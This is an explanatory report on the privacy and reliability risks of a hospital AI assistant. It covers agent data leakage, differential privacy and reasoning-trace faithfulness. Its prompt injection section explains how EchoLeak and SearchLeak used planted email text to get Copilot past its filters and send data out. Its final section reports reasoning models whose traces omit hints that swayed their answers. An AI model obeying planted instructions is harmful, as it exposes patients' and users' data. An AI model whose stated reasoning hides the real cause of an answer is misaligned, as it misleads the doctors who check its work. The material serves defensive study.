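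Agents were best at guarding facts that look secret. On average they leaked 17.1% of credit card details and 29.4% of US social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. They also broke health privacy rules less often than general data protection rules. This is only partly reassuring for the hospital, because a booking at a cancer clinic can reveal as much as a diagnosis.

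### Is leaking the price of being useful?

Models that pass on more of what a recipient needs also tend to leak more. Fu and colleagues found a moderate correlation, about 0.4, between passing on needed information and both kinds of failure. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern when two agents talked to each other, each with its own user's memories, and concluded that the link is a structural feature of current systems. Results from AgentCIScope count against such a strong conclusion. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 completed almost the same share of tasks, but Kimi K3 leaked at least twice as often in the same framework. Some models are evidently much better than others at completing tasks without oversharing, though none of those tested did so reliably.

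A model's size and reasoning are poor predictors of how much it will leak. Fu and colleagues found that larger versions of GPT-4.1 leaked more, while Sharma and colleagues found that smaller models often leaked more than larger ones. More reasoning slightly reduced GPT-5's leaks, but in the conversations between agents, models that reasoned before answering leaked more than their counterparts that did not. The two teams used different models and tasks, so both may be right about the cases they tested. The hospital would therefore have to test the exact system it plans to use.

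Sharma and colleagues found that leakage rose by up to three times when a conversation lasted six turns instead of one. They tested only open models of modest size, but the finding matters if the family doctor's practice has its own assistant that replies to the hospital's assistant with questions.

### Secrets that no single record contains

A record that looks harmless when an assistant stores it can become revealing later. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to note the date of an appointment. In another session the user mentions a booking code, and in a third the assistant sees a public directory in which that code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. Together the three sessions imply that the user is in counselling, though none of them states it. If the assistant later tells the user's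 employer that she will be away that day, it could name the programme.

Their benchmark, MemJoin, has 288 invented cases of this kind. A case qualified only if three models confirmed that no single session revealed the secret and at least two found it in the complete history. Six memory systems then stored the sessions one by one. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, received up to five items from a system's memory and carried out an ordinary task that did not require the secret. The researchers ran each case three times and counted the secret as disclosed if at least two answers linked the right person to the service, the place and the date.

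The model disclosed the secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, compared with 22.9% when it had the complete history in its context and none when it had no history. The rates with memory systems were lower partly because some systems had lost the relevant facts or failed to retrieve them, which is not a deliberate safeguard. A-Mem, the memory system with the highest rate, always supplied all three facts. In 15 of the 40 cases where the model disclosed the secret using A-Mem, it had not done so with the complete history, so reorganising old records may sometimes make a connection easier to see.

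The links between records mattered as much as their contents. When several records shared a name or identifier, Yang and colleagues replaced it with a different label in each place it appeared, but left the service, the site and the date readable. Disclosure fell from 15.0% to 1.9% with a system called MemGPT and from 16.4% to 7.7% with another called A-Mem. A hospital could apply this remedy only in part, because its assistant has to know which records belong to the same patient.

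Another remedy, masking the sensitive facts themselves, stopped disclosure completely, but with A-Mem it also cut the share of tasks completed from 20.2% to 5.2%. Having a second model check each answer against a description of what the task permitted removed nearly all disclosures without reducing overall completion, but somebody has to supply that description for every kind of task. Qwen3.5-9B completed few tasks even without these measures, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much they would reduce a more capable assistant's task completion.

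### What the benchmarks cannot show

None of these percentages is an estimate of how often assistants leak in real offices or hospitals. The researchers invented the data and put something sensitive within reach in every task, whereas many real tasks involve nothing that the recipient should not see. For AgentCIScope, Guo and colleagues also reworded requests to encourage oversharing, then kept only the tasks in which another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had leaked. AgentCIScope is therefore useful for comparing agents, but not for predicting how often they will leak in practice.

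People also disagree about what counts as a leak. For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked 599 people to judge messages written by agents. Two people judging the same message agreed 78.4% of the time on whether it contained a leak. After correction for chance, their agreement was 0.558 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which the researchers call moderate. When Guo and colleagues had a person check 50 of their tasks, the checker agreed that 94.3% of the facts marked as protected should be, but thought it acceptable to tell hotel staff some of a guest's preferences. Agents leaked preferences more than any other category, so part of that 84.7% may reflect disagreement about what is acceptable to share.

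The hospital could estimate its own leak rate by having clinicians review a random sample of drafts, but the sample would need to be large. If the reviewers found no leaks in 300 letters, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At a hospital that discharges 50 patients a day, a 1% rate would mean about 180 letters containing leaks each year.

### Prompt injection

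In all these tests the model overshared without anybody trying to steal data. Prompt injection is a deliberate attack in which somebody plants text in material that a model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term, complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that many people now use it to mean tricking a chatbot into saying something embarrassing. The more serious case for the hospital is an outsider who never uses the assistant and only has to get it to read a document, such as a referral letter.

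Willison named the attack after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can prevent that by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, because the hospital's instructions and the referral letter reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark where the letter begins and train the model to give the hospital's instructions priority, but these measures only make the model less likely to follow instructions in the letter.

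The distinction is also hard to draw in principle. "Please repeat the blood test in two weeks" is an instruction inside a document, and a good discharge summary should include it. So the model cannot ignore every request in the material it reads. It has to separate the requests that belong in the document from planted ones, and an attacker can word a planted request to look as if it belongs.

Suppliers sell filters that detect planted instructions, often claiming they catch 95% of attacks. Willison calls that a failing grade by the standards of web security. If an attacker sends 20 different letters, each with an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets through. Real attempts are not independent, but an attacker who learns from each failure could do better than that.

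### Three conditions for data theft

Some assistants that obey a planted instruction still can't give data away. Willison argues that theft becomes possible when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The hospital assistant has all three because it reads patient records, reads scanned letters from outside the hospital, and sends email.

This kind of theft requires access to patient records, exposure to outside letters and a way to send data out, so removing any one of them prevents it. The assistant would be useless without patient records, and without outside letters it would miss important medical history. Limiting where it can send data is more practical. For example, ordinary software could take the family doctor's address from an official register, so the model never chooses the recipient. Text planted in an outside letter might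 still corrupt the letter the assistant writes, but it could not redirect that letter to a stranger.

However, the routes by which data can leave are easy to overlook. An assistant that cannot send email may still be able to load an image from the web or show the user a link, and the address of either can carry stolen data. Willison lists 17 products and tools in which people found flaws of this kind between April 2023 and June 2025, including some from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the specific route. But the models could still obey planted text, so the next overlooked route created a new flaw.

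### EchoLeak and SearchLeak

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an organisation's mail and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that an outsider could have stolen data by sending a single email, without the recipient clicking on anything. Copilot searches mail for useful background, so it could find the email, follow the instructions inside and put confidential material in a web address. The software would then request that address automatically, sending the material to the attacker.

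Microsoft had defences against each step. A filter looked for planted instructions, another mechanism removed links from answers, and a list of approved sites limited where the software could connect. The attack got past all three, the last by sending the data through an approved Microsoft service. Willison saw EchoLeak as another case that met his three conditions.

The security company Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and Aim published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, but Reddy and Gujral report no sign that anyone had used it for a real theft. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that such a theft was possible in a widely used product, but it doesn't indicate how often thefts happen.

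A similar flaw turned up in the same product a year later. *SearchLeak* (2026), which the security company Varonis published on 15 June, describes how one click on a link could have exposed emails, login codes, meeting details and private files. According to The Next Web, tools that screen for suspicious links were unlikely to catch it because it pointed to a genuine Microsoft address. Microsoft has since fixed this flaw too.

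SearchLeak required a click and EchoLeak did not, but both combined a prompt injection with weaknesses in the ordinary software around the model. Varonis describes two of the three flaws in SearchLeak as classic web security bugs. That helps the hospital somewhat, because its security staff already know how to find and fix such bugs, but nobody yet knows how to make a model ignore every planted instruction.

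### The provider's copy

Most hospitals would rent a model rather than run their own, so every record the assistant reads would pass through another company's computers. Providers log inputs and outputs, for instance to investigate faults and misuse. A contract may promise that the provider will delete these logs after 30 days, but a court can order the provider to keep them, as one did with ChatGPT logs.

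The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models, and other publishers later joined the case. The publishers wanted users' conversations as evidence of what ChatGPT reproduces. On 13 May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve its output logs. Willison pointed out that the order covered temporary chats and outputs sent to paying customers through OpenAI's API, which lets other organisations' software use the model. OpenAI had previously kept both for 30 days. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it fought the requirement and restored users' control over their chats.

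The parties then argued about how many conversations the publishers' lawyers could see. OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion. In July 2025 the publishers asked for a sample of 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI later objected to handing over all 20 million. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to do so on 7 November and refused in December to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). District Judge Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, and OpenAI complied.

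Wang did weigh users' privacy, and Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards she considered sufficient. The sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, the company removed identifying details, and a protective order restricted what the lawyers could do with the material. OpenAI says its access controls are also meant to prevent the Times from copying or printing anything irrelevant to the case.

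The second safeguard gives an uncertain amount of protection, because the law firm Anderson Kill says it is unclear how thoroughly the process removed personal information. MemJoin shows why thorough removal is difficult, since a conversation that mentions a rare illness, a small town and an unusual job may identify somebody without containing a name. The protective order matters more in such a case, because it binds the people who might recognise the user.

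In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million ChatGPT logs, from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Whitford and Rubenfeld reported in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026) that OpenAI had only recently discovered these logs and that the parties still had to discuss privacy protections for them.

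On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for withholding evidence. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) quotes a lawyer for the newspapers who accused the company of "hiding and destroying evidence". The accusations include deleting conversation logs, so a provider that expects to be sued has a strong reason to delete less. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by 2 November the publishers were waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could decide all or part of the case without a trial.

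The 20 million conversations came from consumer accounts between December 2022 and November 2024 and excluded deleted and temporary chats. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) adds that the order did not affect business or API customers. A hospital's conversations through the API would not have been in that sample, but the earlier preservation order could still have kept its patients' data on OpenAI's computers for longer than the hospital had agreed.

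The problem is not limited to OpenAI, which says that Anthropic was willing to produce five million conversations in a separate lawsuit. The surest protection is to send the provider less data. The hospital could remove the patient's name, address and date of birth before the model reads the record, and have its own software put them back in the finished letter. It could also run the model on its own computers, but then it would hold the logs, and a court could order it to produce them.

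## Can training be changed so that a model keeps no individual's secrets?

A hospital that trains a model on patient notes can strip names from them, delete repeated notes, train jointly with other hospitals without pooling records, or try to remove a patient's influence from the finished model. These measures reduce leakage, but none of them sets a limit on how much one patient's notes can affect the model. Differential privacy does, but the model learns fewer facts and makes more false statements.

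### Removing names

US health privacy rules let a hospital share notes after it has removed 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and dates of birth. Software usually removes them, and how well it works depends on where the notes come from. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test in which a tool trained on one collection of hospital notes found only 39% of the names in nursing notes from another source. Tools that looked names up in a dictionary found 97%. So a hospital would have to test any tool on its own notes.

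Even perfect removal of identifiers leaves clues to a patient's identity. In children's cancer care, a named specialist centre, a rare diagnosis and a date of treatment can together identify a child (*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, 2026; PHI is protected health information).

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, measured how much such clues reveal. They took 222,949 notes from a New York hospital, removed the identifiers with a widely used tool, and trained a small language model to predict six facts about each patient or note, including the patient's sex and neighbourhood and the month of the note. The model predicted sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time. For neighbourhood, its AUC was 0.78, compared with 0.83 with the identifiers left in and 0.59 from the diagnosis alone.

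They then looked for patients who matched the guesses and picked one at random. At best, they found the right person 0.34% of the time, about 37 times as often as by guessing the most common answers. In a collection of 50,000 patients, that would be about 170 people. They assumed the attacker had a database of every patient, which few outsiders have, but an attacker who also knew a patient's job or hobbies could do better than a random pick.

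Removing names is still worthwhile, because a memorized passage usually does less harm if it names nobody. But the diagnosis and history in a medical note can also identify the patient, and the assistant would learn very little from a note without them.

### Removing duplicates

Models memorize text more strongly when it is repeated, so developers commonly delete repeated text before training. But hospital notes rarely repeat exactly, because a doctor who copies yesterday's note into today's will change the date, the temperature and perhaps a dose.

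Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, tested whether such near-copies contribute to memorization. They trained four small models on invented 100-token passages along with altered copies, then used membership inference to measure how well the models had memorized the originals. A copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced had 60–65% of the effect of an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced had 13–19%. Shared wording contributed much more to memorization than shared meaning did.

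If the hospital's notes behaved the same way, a note and 19 later versions, each with a tenth of the words changed, would have about the effect of 12 exact copies. A filter that deletes only identical notes would remove none of them. Near-copies also remain in large public collections. In SlimPajama, whose makers had already removed duplicate documents, Shilov and colleagues found that a passage with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 near-copies.

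The hospital could use looser matching, or keep only the last version of each note. But a note that occurs once still leaves a trace, as the OLMo experiment showed, and fine-tuning comes too late in training for that trace to fade.

### Training without pooling records

Several hospitals may want to build one model without showing each other their notes. In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own notes and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the parameters. The server averages the changes and sends the improved model back to the hospitals, and the cycle repeats. The notes never leave the hospital, but the changes depend on the notes and so carry information about them.

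Parampottupadam, Martínez Mora and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports*, tested how much training text a dishonest server could recover from the updates hospitals send it. Using public medical texts and six simulated hospitals, they rebuilt between 27% and 75% of 32-token pieces exactly. The share depended mainly on how many pieces each update combined. For discharge summaries in one set-up, the server recovered 64.7% of pieces when an update combined 64 of them and 27.3% when it combined 256.

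This was deliberately a worst case. The model was tiny, the hospitals used no defences, and the server had added a component to the shared model that a routine check of the model's size would have revealed. The researchers expect much lower rates where hospitals make such checks, add noise to their updates and use secure aggregation, which shows the server only the hospitals' combined updates.

Secure aggregation doesn't protect the finished model, which every participant receives. Federated learning keeps the raw notes at each hospital, but the model can still memorize them. In *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) simulated four organisations fine-tuning shared models on emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, using each email only once. Given the first 80% of an email midway through training, a model with 8 billion parameters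 completed the rest almost perfectly in 1.4% of cases, compared with 0.4% for a model with 1 billion. A participant who compared successive versions of the shared model could recover more.

### Unlearning

The GDPR gives patients a right, with exceptions, to have their data erased. If a former patient asks for this, the hospital can delete the notes and retrain the model without them. Retraining is certain to remove the notes' influence, but the hospital has to repeat it for every request. Unlearning methods take less computation because they adjust the existing model until it no longer reproduces the unwanted text.

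Unlearning often changes a model's parameters so little that ordinary compression undoes it. To save memory, organisations often round each parameter to 4 bits, which leaves only 16 possible levels. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) estimates that unlearning changes each parameter of an 8-billion-parameter model by about a millionth, while neighbouring levels lie about 840 millionths apart. Most parameters therefore round to the same level they would have without unlearning, and the compressed model behaves much like the original. The paper cites an earlier study in which up to 83% of the forgotten knowledge came back.

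*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods on a Llama 3 model. None achieved all three of thorough forgetting, a useful model and resistance to 4-bit compression, although rounding to 8 bits did no harm.

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports better results for a newer method. When a model that had unlearned a set of news articles was compressed to 4 bits, its score for word-for-word recall rose from 1.1 to 5.8. But its score for knowledge of what the articles reported rose from 19.4 to 28.8, so some of the facts came back even though the wording mostly did not. A patient's privacy depends on the facts rather than the wording, so a hospital that relies on unlearning should at least test the compressed model it will run.

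### What differential privacy guarantees

The hospital can test these measures only against known attacks. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, limits what any attack can achieve, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

It compares two training runs, one that includes a patient's note and one that does not. If both runs produce any given model with nearly the same probability, then nobody can learn much from the finished model about whether the note was there or what was in it. Formally, a training procedure *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

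Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *Y*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*A*(*D′*) ∈ *Y*] + δ

for every pair of datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one record, and for every set *Y* of possible results.

- *A* is the training procedure. It includes random choices, so the same data can lead to different models, and *A*(*D*) is the model that comes out when the data is *D*.
- *D* and *D′* are identical except that one contains a record that the other lacks. The limit applies in both directions.
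- *Y* is any group of possible models, for example all those that would complete a certain patient's name with "is HIV positive". The symbol ∈ means "belongs to".
- Pr is the probability over the random choices in training.
- ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and e is the constant 2.718. The factor e^ε limits how much more probable one record can make any result. At ε = 0 the factor is 1 and the record has no influence, while at ε = 2 it is about 7.4. A smaller ε means stricter privacy.
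- δ (delta) is a small extra probability that allows for rare cases in which the factor alone would not hold.

δ has to be very small. A procedure that simply published each record with probability δ would satisfy the definition, so with 100,000 records and a δ of 1 in 100,000, it would expose one patient on average. Developers therefore set δ below one divided by the number of records.

Differential privacy's guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows, and later changes to the model can't weaken it unless they use the original data again. For example, compressing a model can undo unlearning but not differential privacy. The guarantee doesn't, however, cover what the model learns from other people's data. If thousands of notes show that doctors prescribe a certain drug only for HIV, anyone who knows that a patient takes the drug can still infer that the patient has HIV.

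### How private training works

In ordinary training, the software calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change each parameter to lower the loss. The standard private method, called DP-SGD, changes how each training step uses these gradients:

1. Sample a batch. The software includes each record in the batch at random, with a small fixed probability. Nobody outside can tell which steps used a particular note, and this uncertainty strengthens the guarantee.
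2. Clip each example's gradient. The software calculates a separate gradient for every record in the batch. A gradient has a length, which measures how strongly the record pulls on the parameters. If the length exceeds a limit *C*, the software scales the gradient down to *C* and keeps its direction.
3. Add noise. The software adds up the clipped gradients and then adds a random number to every entry of the total. These numbers come from a bell curve with standard deviation σ*C*, where σ is called the noise multiplier.
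4. Account for the total. Every step uses up some privacy. An accounting program combines σ, the sampling probability and the number of steps into one ε for the whole run, at a chosen δ. Developers usually choose ε first and let the program work out how much noise they need.

If *g*ᵢ is the gradient of record *i* and *B* is the batch size, the parameters move against the direction of

(1/*B*) × [ Σ *g*ᵢ × min(1, *C*/‖*g*ᵢ‖) + noise ].

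Clipping allows a moderate amount of noise to work. Without it, a note with a rare surname and an unusual illness could change the total so much that its effect would stand out. After clipping, any one note changes the total by at most *C*, and noise of a similar size can hide that change.

The accounting has to include everything developers do with the private data. If the hospital tries ten training settings on its notes and keeps the best, the nine rejected runs also use up some of the privacy budget. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (2026) describes a way to find good settings on a small model and carry them over to a larger one. The paper's stated budget of ε = 2 covers only the final training, but its full accounting shows that the search adds little.

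### What a budget of 2 means for a patient

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Suppose the insurer tests whether a customer's letter was in the HIV clinic's training data. Let *Y* be all the models for which its test gives the answer "yes". If the letter was not in the data, the probability of a "yes" is the test's false-positive rate. If it was, the probability is the share of members that the test catches. So

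share of members caught ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

At ε = 2 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test can identify at most 7.39 × 0.1%, or about 0.74%, of members, plus a negligible δ. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the limit is about 7.4%. The attack on models fine-tuned on clinical notes identified 43% of members at that rate, so private training at ε = 2 would rule out such a result.

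The limit is less reassuring for someone the insurer already suspects. An insurer that starts out 50% sure could become up to 88% sure. For someone picked at random from a region where 200 of 100,000 patients attended the clinic, the probability could rise from 0.2% to at most about 1.5%.

The guarantee also weakens quickly if several records contain the same secret. Removing one record changes any probability by a factor of at most e², so removing five can change it by a factor of up to (e²)⁵ = e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which makes the effective ε 10. The table leaves out δ, which also grows but stays small if it started out tiny.

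| Records with the secret | Effective ε | Most members a test can catch at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.74% |
| 2 | 4 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 6 | 40% |
| 4 | 8 | 99.97% |
| 5 | 10 | 99.995% |

These are upper limits, and a real attack may fall far short of them. But with five records the guarantee rules out almost nothing, and a patient with a long illness may have twenty. The hospital can solve most of this by treating all of a patient's notes as one record, so that the software clips their combined gradient. The model then learns less from each patient. Combining the notes also doesn't protect a secret that appears in somebody else's notes, as a hereditary disease might appear in a sister's. Removing duplicates also helps, because it reduces the number of records that share a secret.

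### VaultGemma

The largest test of this method so far is VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model that Google released openly in 2025. Google trained it from scratch with differential privacy, at ε = 2 and a δ of about 1 in 9 billion (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025, *VaultGemma*). Developers more often apply differential privacy only in fine-tuning, which leaves the original training data unprotected. That may be acceptable to a hospital that only needs to protect the notes it uses for fine-tuning.

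The guarantee covers individual sequences of 1,024 tokens (roughly 760 words), not people or whole documents. Some documents appeared up to seven times in the training data, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate sequence. For a short document with seven copies, the effective ε could therefore be 14.

To test for memorization, the researchers took about a million training samples, gave the model 50 tokens of each and compared its next 50 with the original. They found no matches, even allowing for small differences, whereas every earlier Gemma model had reproduced some of its training text. This test can't show whether the model has memorized something as short as a two-word diagnosis, so for short secrets the mathematical guarantee is better evidence.

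The model pays for this in ability, and most of all in factual knowledge:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, without privacy | GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Easier school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Judging social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |

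Gemma 3 also had different training data, so privacy may not explain the whole gap. Sinha and colleagues estimate that private training is about five years behind ordinary training.

Differentially private training also needs far more computation. The noise added at each step doesn't grow with the batch, so it matters less in large batches. VaultGemma's batches held about 518,000 sequences, with a noise multiplier of 0.614. Across a billion parameters, that noise has a total length of about 19,000 times the clipping limit. Because each sequence's gradient is clipped to that limit, the gradients of 4,096 sequences could never add up to as much as the noise, while those of 518,000 can add up to far more. Fine-tuning is easier in this respect because developers can leave most parameters fixed and add noise to only a few million. According to Google Research's announcement, *VaultGemma*, noise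 also makes training less stable.

As of December 2026, no language model larger than VaultGemma that was trained from scratch with differential privacy appears to be public. In a June talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) still used VaultGemma as the proof that the method works at production scale, then turned to private fine-tuning. The amount of computation needed helps to explain the lack of larger models. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that, for the same large amount of computation, the best size is about 100 million parameters for a private model and about 10 billion for an ordinary one.

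VaultGemma would not suit the hospital as it stands. It can take in only 1,024 tokens at a time, according to Google's model card, *vaultgemma 1b*, and most patients' records are longer than that.

### Why private models make more false statements

Ramesh and colleagues found that privately trained models, which learn fewer facts, made more false statements rather than writing less or keeping to generalities. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 on AI topics, most of which were too recent for GPT-J's original training data to cover. They then gave the model each title, had it write the article, split the result into single claims and checked these against the real article.

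| Training | Claims supported, AI topics | Claims supported, science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Not fine-tuned | 32.9% | 52.1% |

On AI topics, fine-tuning with ε = 8 did no better than no fine-tuning. The drop at ε = 16 was less certain because it was not statistically significant when the researchers compared the models topic by topic. These scores came from an automated checker, which makes mistakes, but human reviewers found the same pattern. In the better articles, they judged 54% of claims to be supported when the model was fine-tuned without differential privacy, and 32% at ε = 16.

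The losses are striking because these privacy budgets are loose. At ε = 8, the formal limit still allows a membership test to identify nearly every member, as the four-record row in the earlier table shows. The hospital could therefore lose accuracy and still have only a weak guarantee.

The likely cause is that private training flattens the model's predictions. Suppose an ordinary model gives the right next word a probability of 0.8, and a privately trained one gives it 0.5. The other 0.5 is spread over other words, many of them wrong, so the software picks a wrong word more often. Ramesh and colleagues counted how many tokens it took to cover 90% of the probability at each position, and this number grew as the privacy budget tightened. On new topics, the order of the candidates also changed, so a wrong word could become the most probable. In a toy model where the researchers had decided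 which facts were true, adding more noise steadily increased the share of false statements.

Some errors were also consistent. Both private models repeatedly described AlphaEvolve, a Google AI system, as a video game. A hospital that asked its assistant the same question several times and trusted the answers that agreed would miss errors like this. Readers also can't rely on awkward text to alert them to errors, because the private models often scored better than the ordinary one on perplexity, a standard measure of how predictable a text is.

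How much this matters depends on where the model gets its facts. Ramesh and colleagues found no significant change in what GPT-J had learned before fine-tuning, so a hospital that fine-tunes a public model privately should not expect it to lose its general medical knowledge. The model in the experiments also wrote from memory, whereas the hospital assistant is given the patient's record. Having the record should reduce false statements but probably not eliminate them. The researchers mention a separate study in which adding noise while a model was writing increased false statements even though the model had retrieved documents to work from. Their own private fine-tuning experiments used only two older models, GPT-J and GPT-2, and did not try training a model to admit uncertainty.

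Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because training can't distinguish a secret from a rare fact. One patient's HIV diagnosis and another's dangerous reaction to a new drug may each appear in a single note, and the limit that hides the diagnosis also keeps the model from learning about the reaction. Ramesh and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on invented facts. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared a total of 15 times during training. At ε = 13 and below, it failed to learn even those that appeared 900 times. The exact numbers won't carry over to the hospital, because GPT-2 is an old model, it had only 30 facts to learn, and noise does the most damage when there is little data.

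The hospital mainly wants its old notes for the style and layout of a good discharge summary, which thousands of notes share and private training can preserve. It can keep rare drug reactions in a reference database that the assistant consults and staff can correct. Before training on any notes, it should compare a privately fine-tuned model with the same public model given only clear instructions and a few invented example letters. If the two write equally good summaries, the hospital has no reason to train a model on its patients' notes.

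## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

Whichever model the hospital chooses, a doctor has to decide whether to sign the letters it drafts. The model's reasoning trace is a good check on a letter only if it shows what produced the diagnosis. A busy doctor may be tempted to read the trace instead of the patient's record, and the letter will look safe to sign if the trace lists sensible findings and reaches a sensible diagnosis.

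Researchers often assume that a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 1,000 papers on reasoning traces from April 2024 to June 2025. In 21.7% of them, the method or the safety argument would fail if traces did not reflect the model's real computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers (40%). That sample is small, but a misleading explanation in medicine can do serious harm.

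### Four tests of an explanation

Suppose a patient arrives short of breath. The assistant's trace notes that her legs are swollen, that a blood test shows strain on the heart and that an X-ray shows fluid on the lungs, and it concludes that she has heart failure. Barez and colleagues set four requirements for such an explanation:

- Causal relevance: each step makes a difference to the answer. If somebody changes "the legs are swollen" to "the legs are not swollen" and the assistant still diagnoses heart failure, that step was irrelevant.
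- Causal dependence: the answer comes from the reasoning. If the referral letter suggested heart failure and the assistant simply adopted the suggestion, the trace fails this test even if every finding in it is true.
- Completeness: the trace includes every factor that mattered. If the patient's bed on the cardiology ward also pushed the assistant towards heart failure, the trace should mention it.
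- Soundness: the steps follow proper rules of reasoning. A trace that calls the blood test normal and then counts it as evidence of heart failure is unsound, although the diagnosis may be right.

The relevance test needs care because good evidence is often redundant. The swollen legs may have influenced the diagnosis even if the blood test and the X-ray were enough to support it. Soundness is also an odd requirement, since a model can reason badly and record that reasoning accurately. Barez and colleagues accept this, but they want explanations that people can use. They require a trace to include only the important causes and how they fit together, not every calculation.

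A doctor can judge soundness by reading the reasoning. Relevance, dependence and completeness concern what caused the answer, so testing them means changing something and seeing whether the answer changes.

### The hint experiment

The usual way to test completeness is to plant a cause and see whether the trace mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 reasoning models whose weights are public:

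1. Ask a question. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, ranging from general knowledge to graduate-level science.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. The prompt might say, for example, that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. This happened in 10,276 of 35,856 runs, or 29%.
4. Count how many of those traces acknowledge the hint. Another language model read the traces and decided.

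The two prompts differ only in the hint, so the hint very probably caused the switch. A trace that gives scientific reasons for C without mentioning the professor leaves out the cause.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that in an experiment of this kind, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%, according to Barez and colleagues. Young's newer figures are mostly higher, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with a rate of 69.7% over all cases. A model's size was almost unrelated to its rate.

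This increase doesn't show that models became more honest, because DeepSeek-R1 was tested in both experiments and scored 74.8% in the second. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement, and that the model's provider may have updated it. Comparisons within Young's experiment are better evidence of progress. DeepSeek's newer model scored 15 percentage points higher than DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 12 points higher than its older relative QwQ-32B, but these are only two pairs.

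The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

| What the hint claimed | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

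A hospital assistant would most often encounter the kinds of hints that models acknowledged least. Patient records are full of earlier diagnoses and senior doctors' opinions, and before long they will include the assistant's own letters. Young also tested only wrong hints, whereas a consultant's opinion is usually right. Young cites an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern held in a hospital, the assistant could rely on consultants' opinions every day and almost never acknowledge it.

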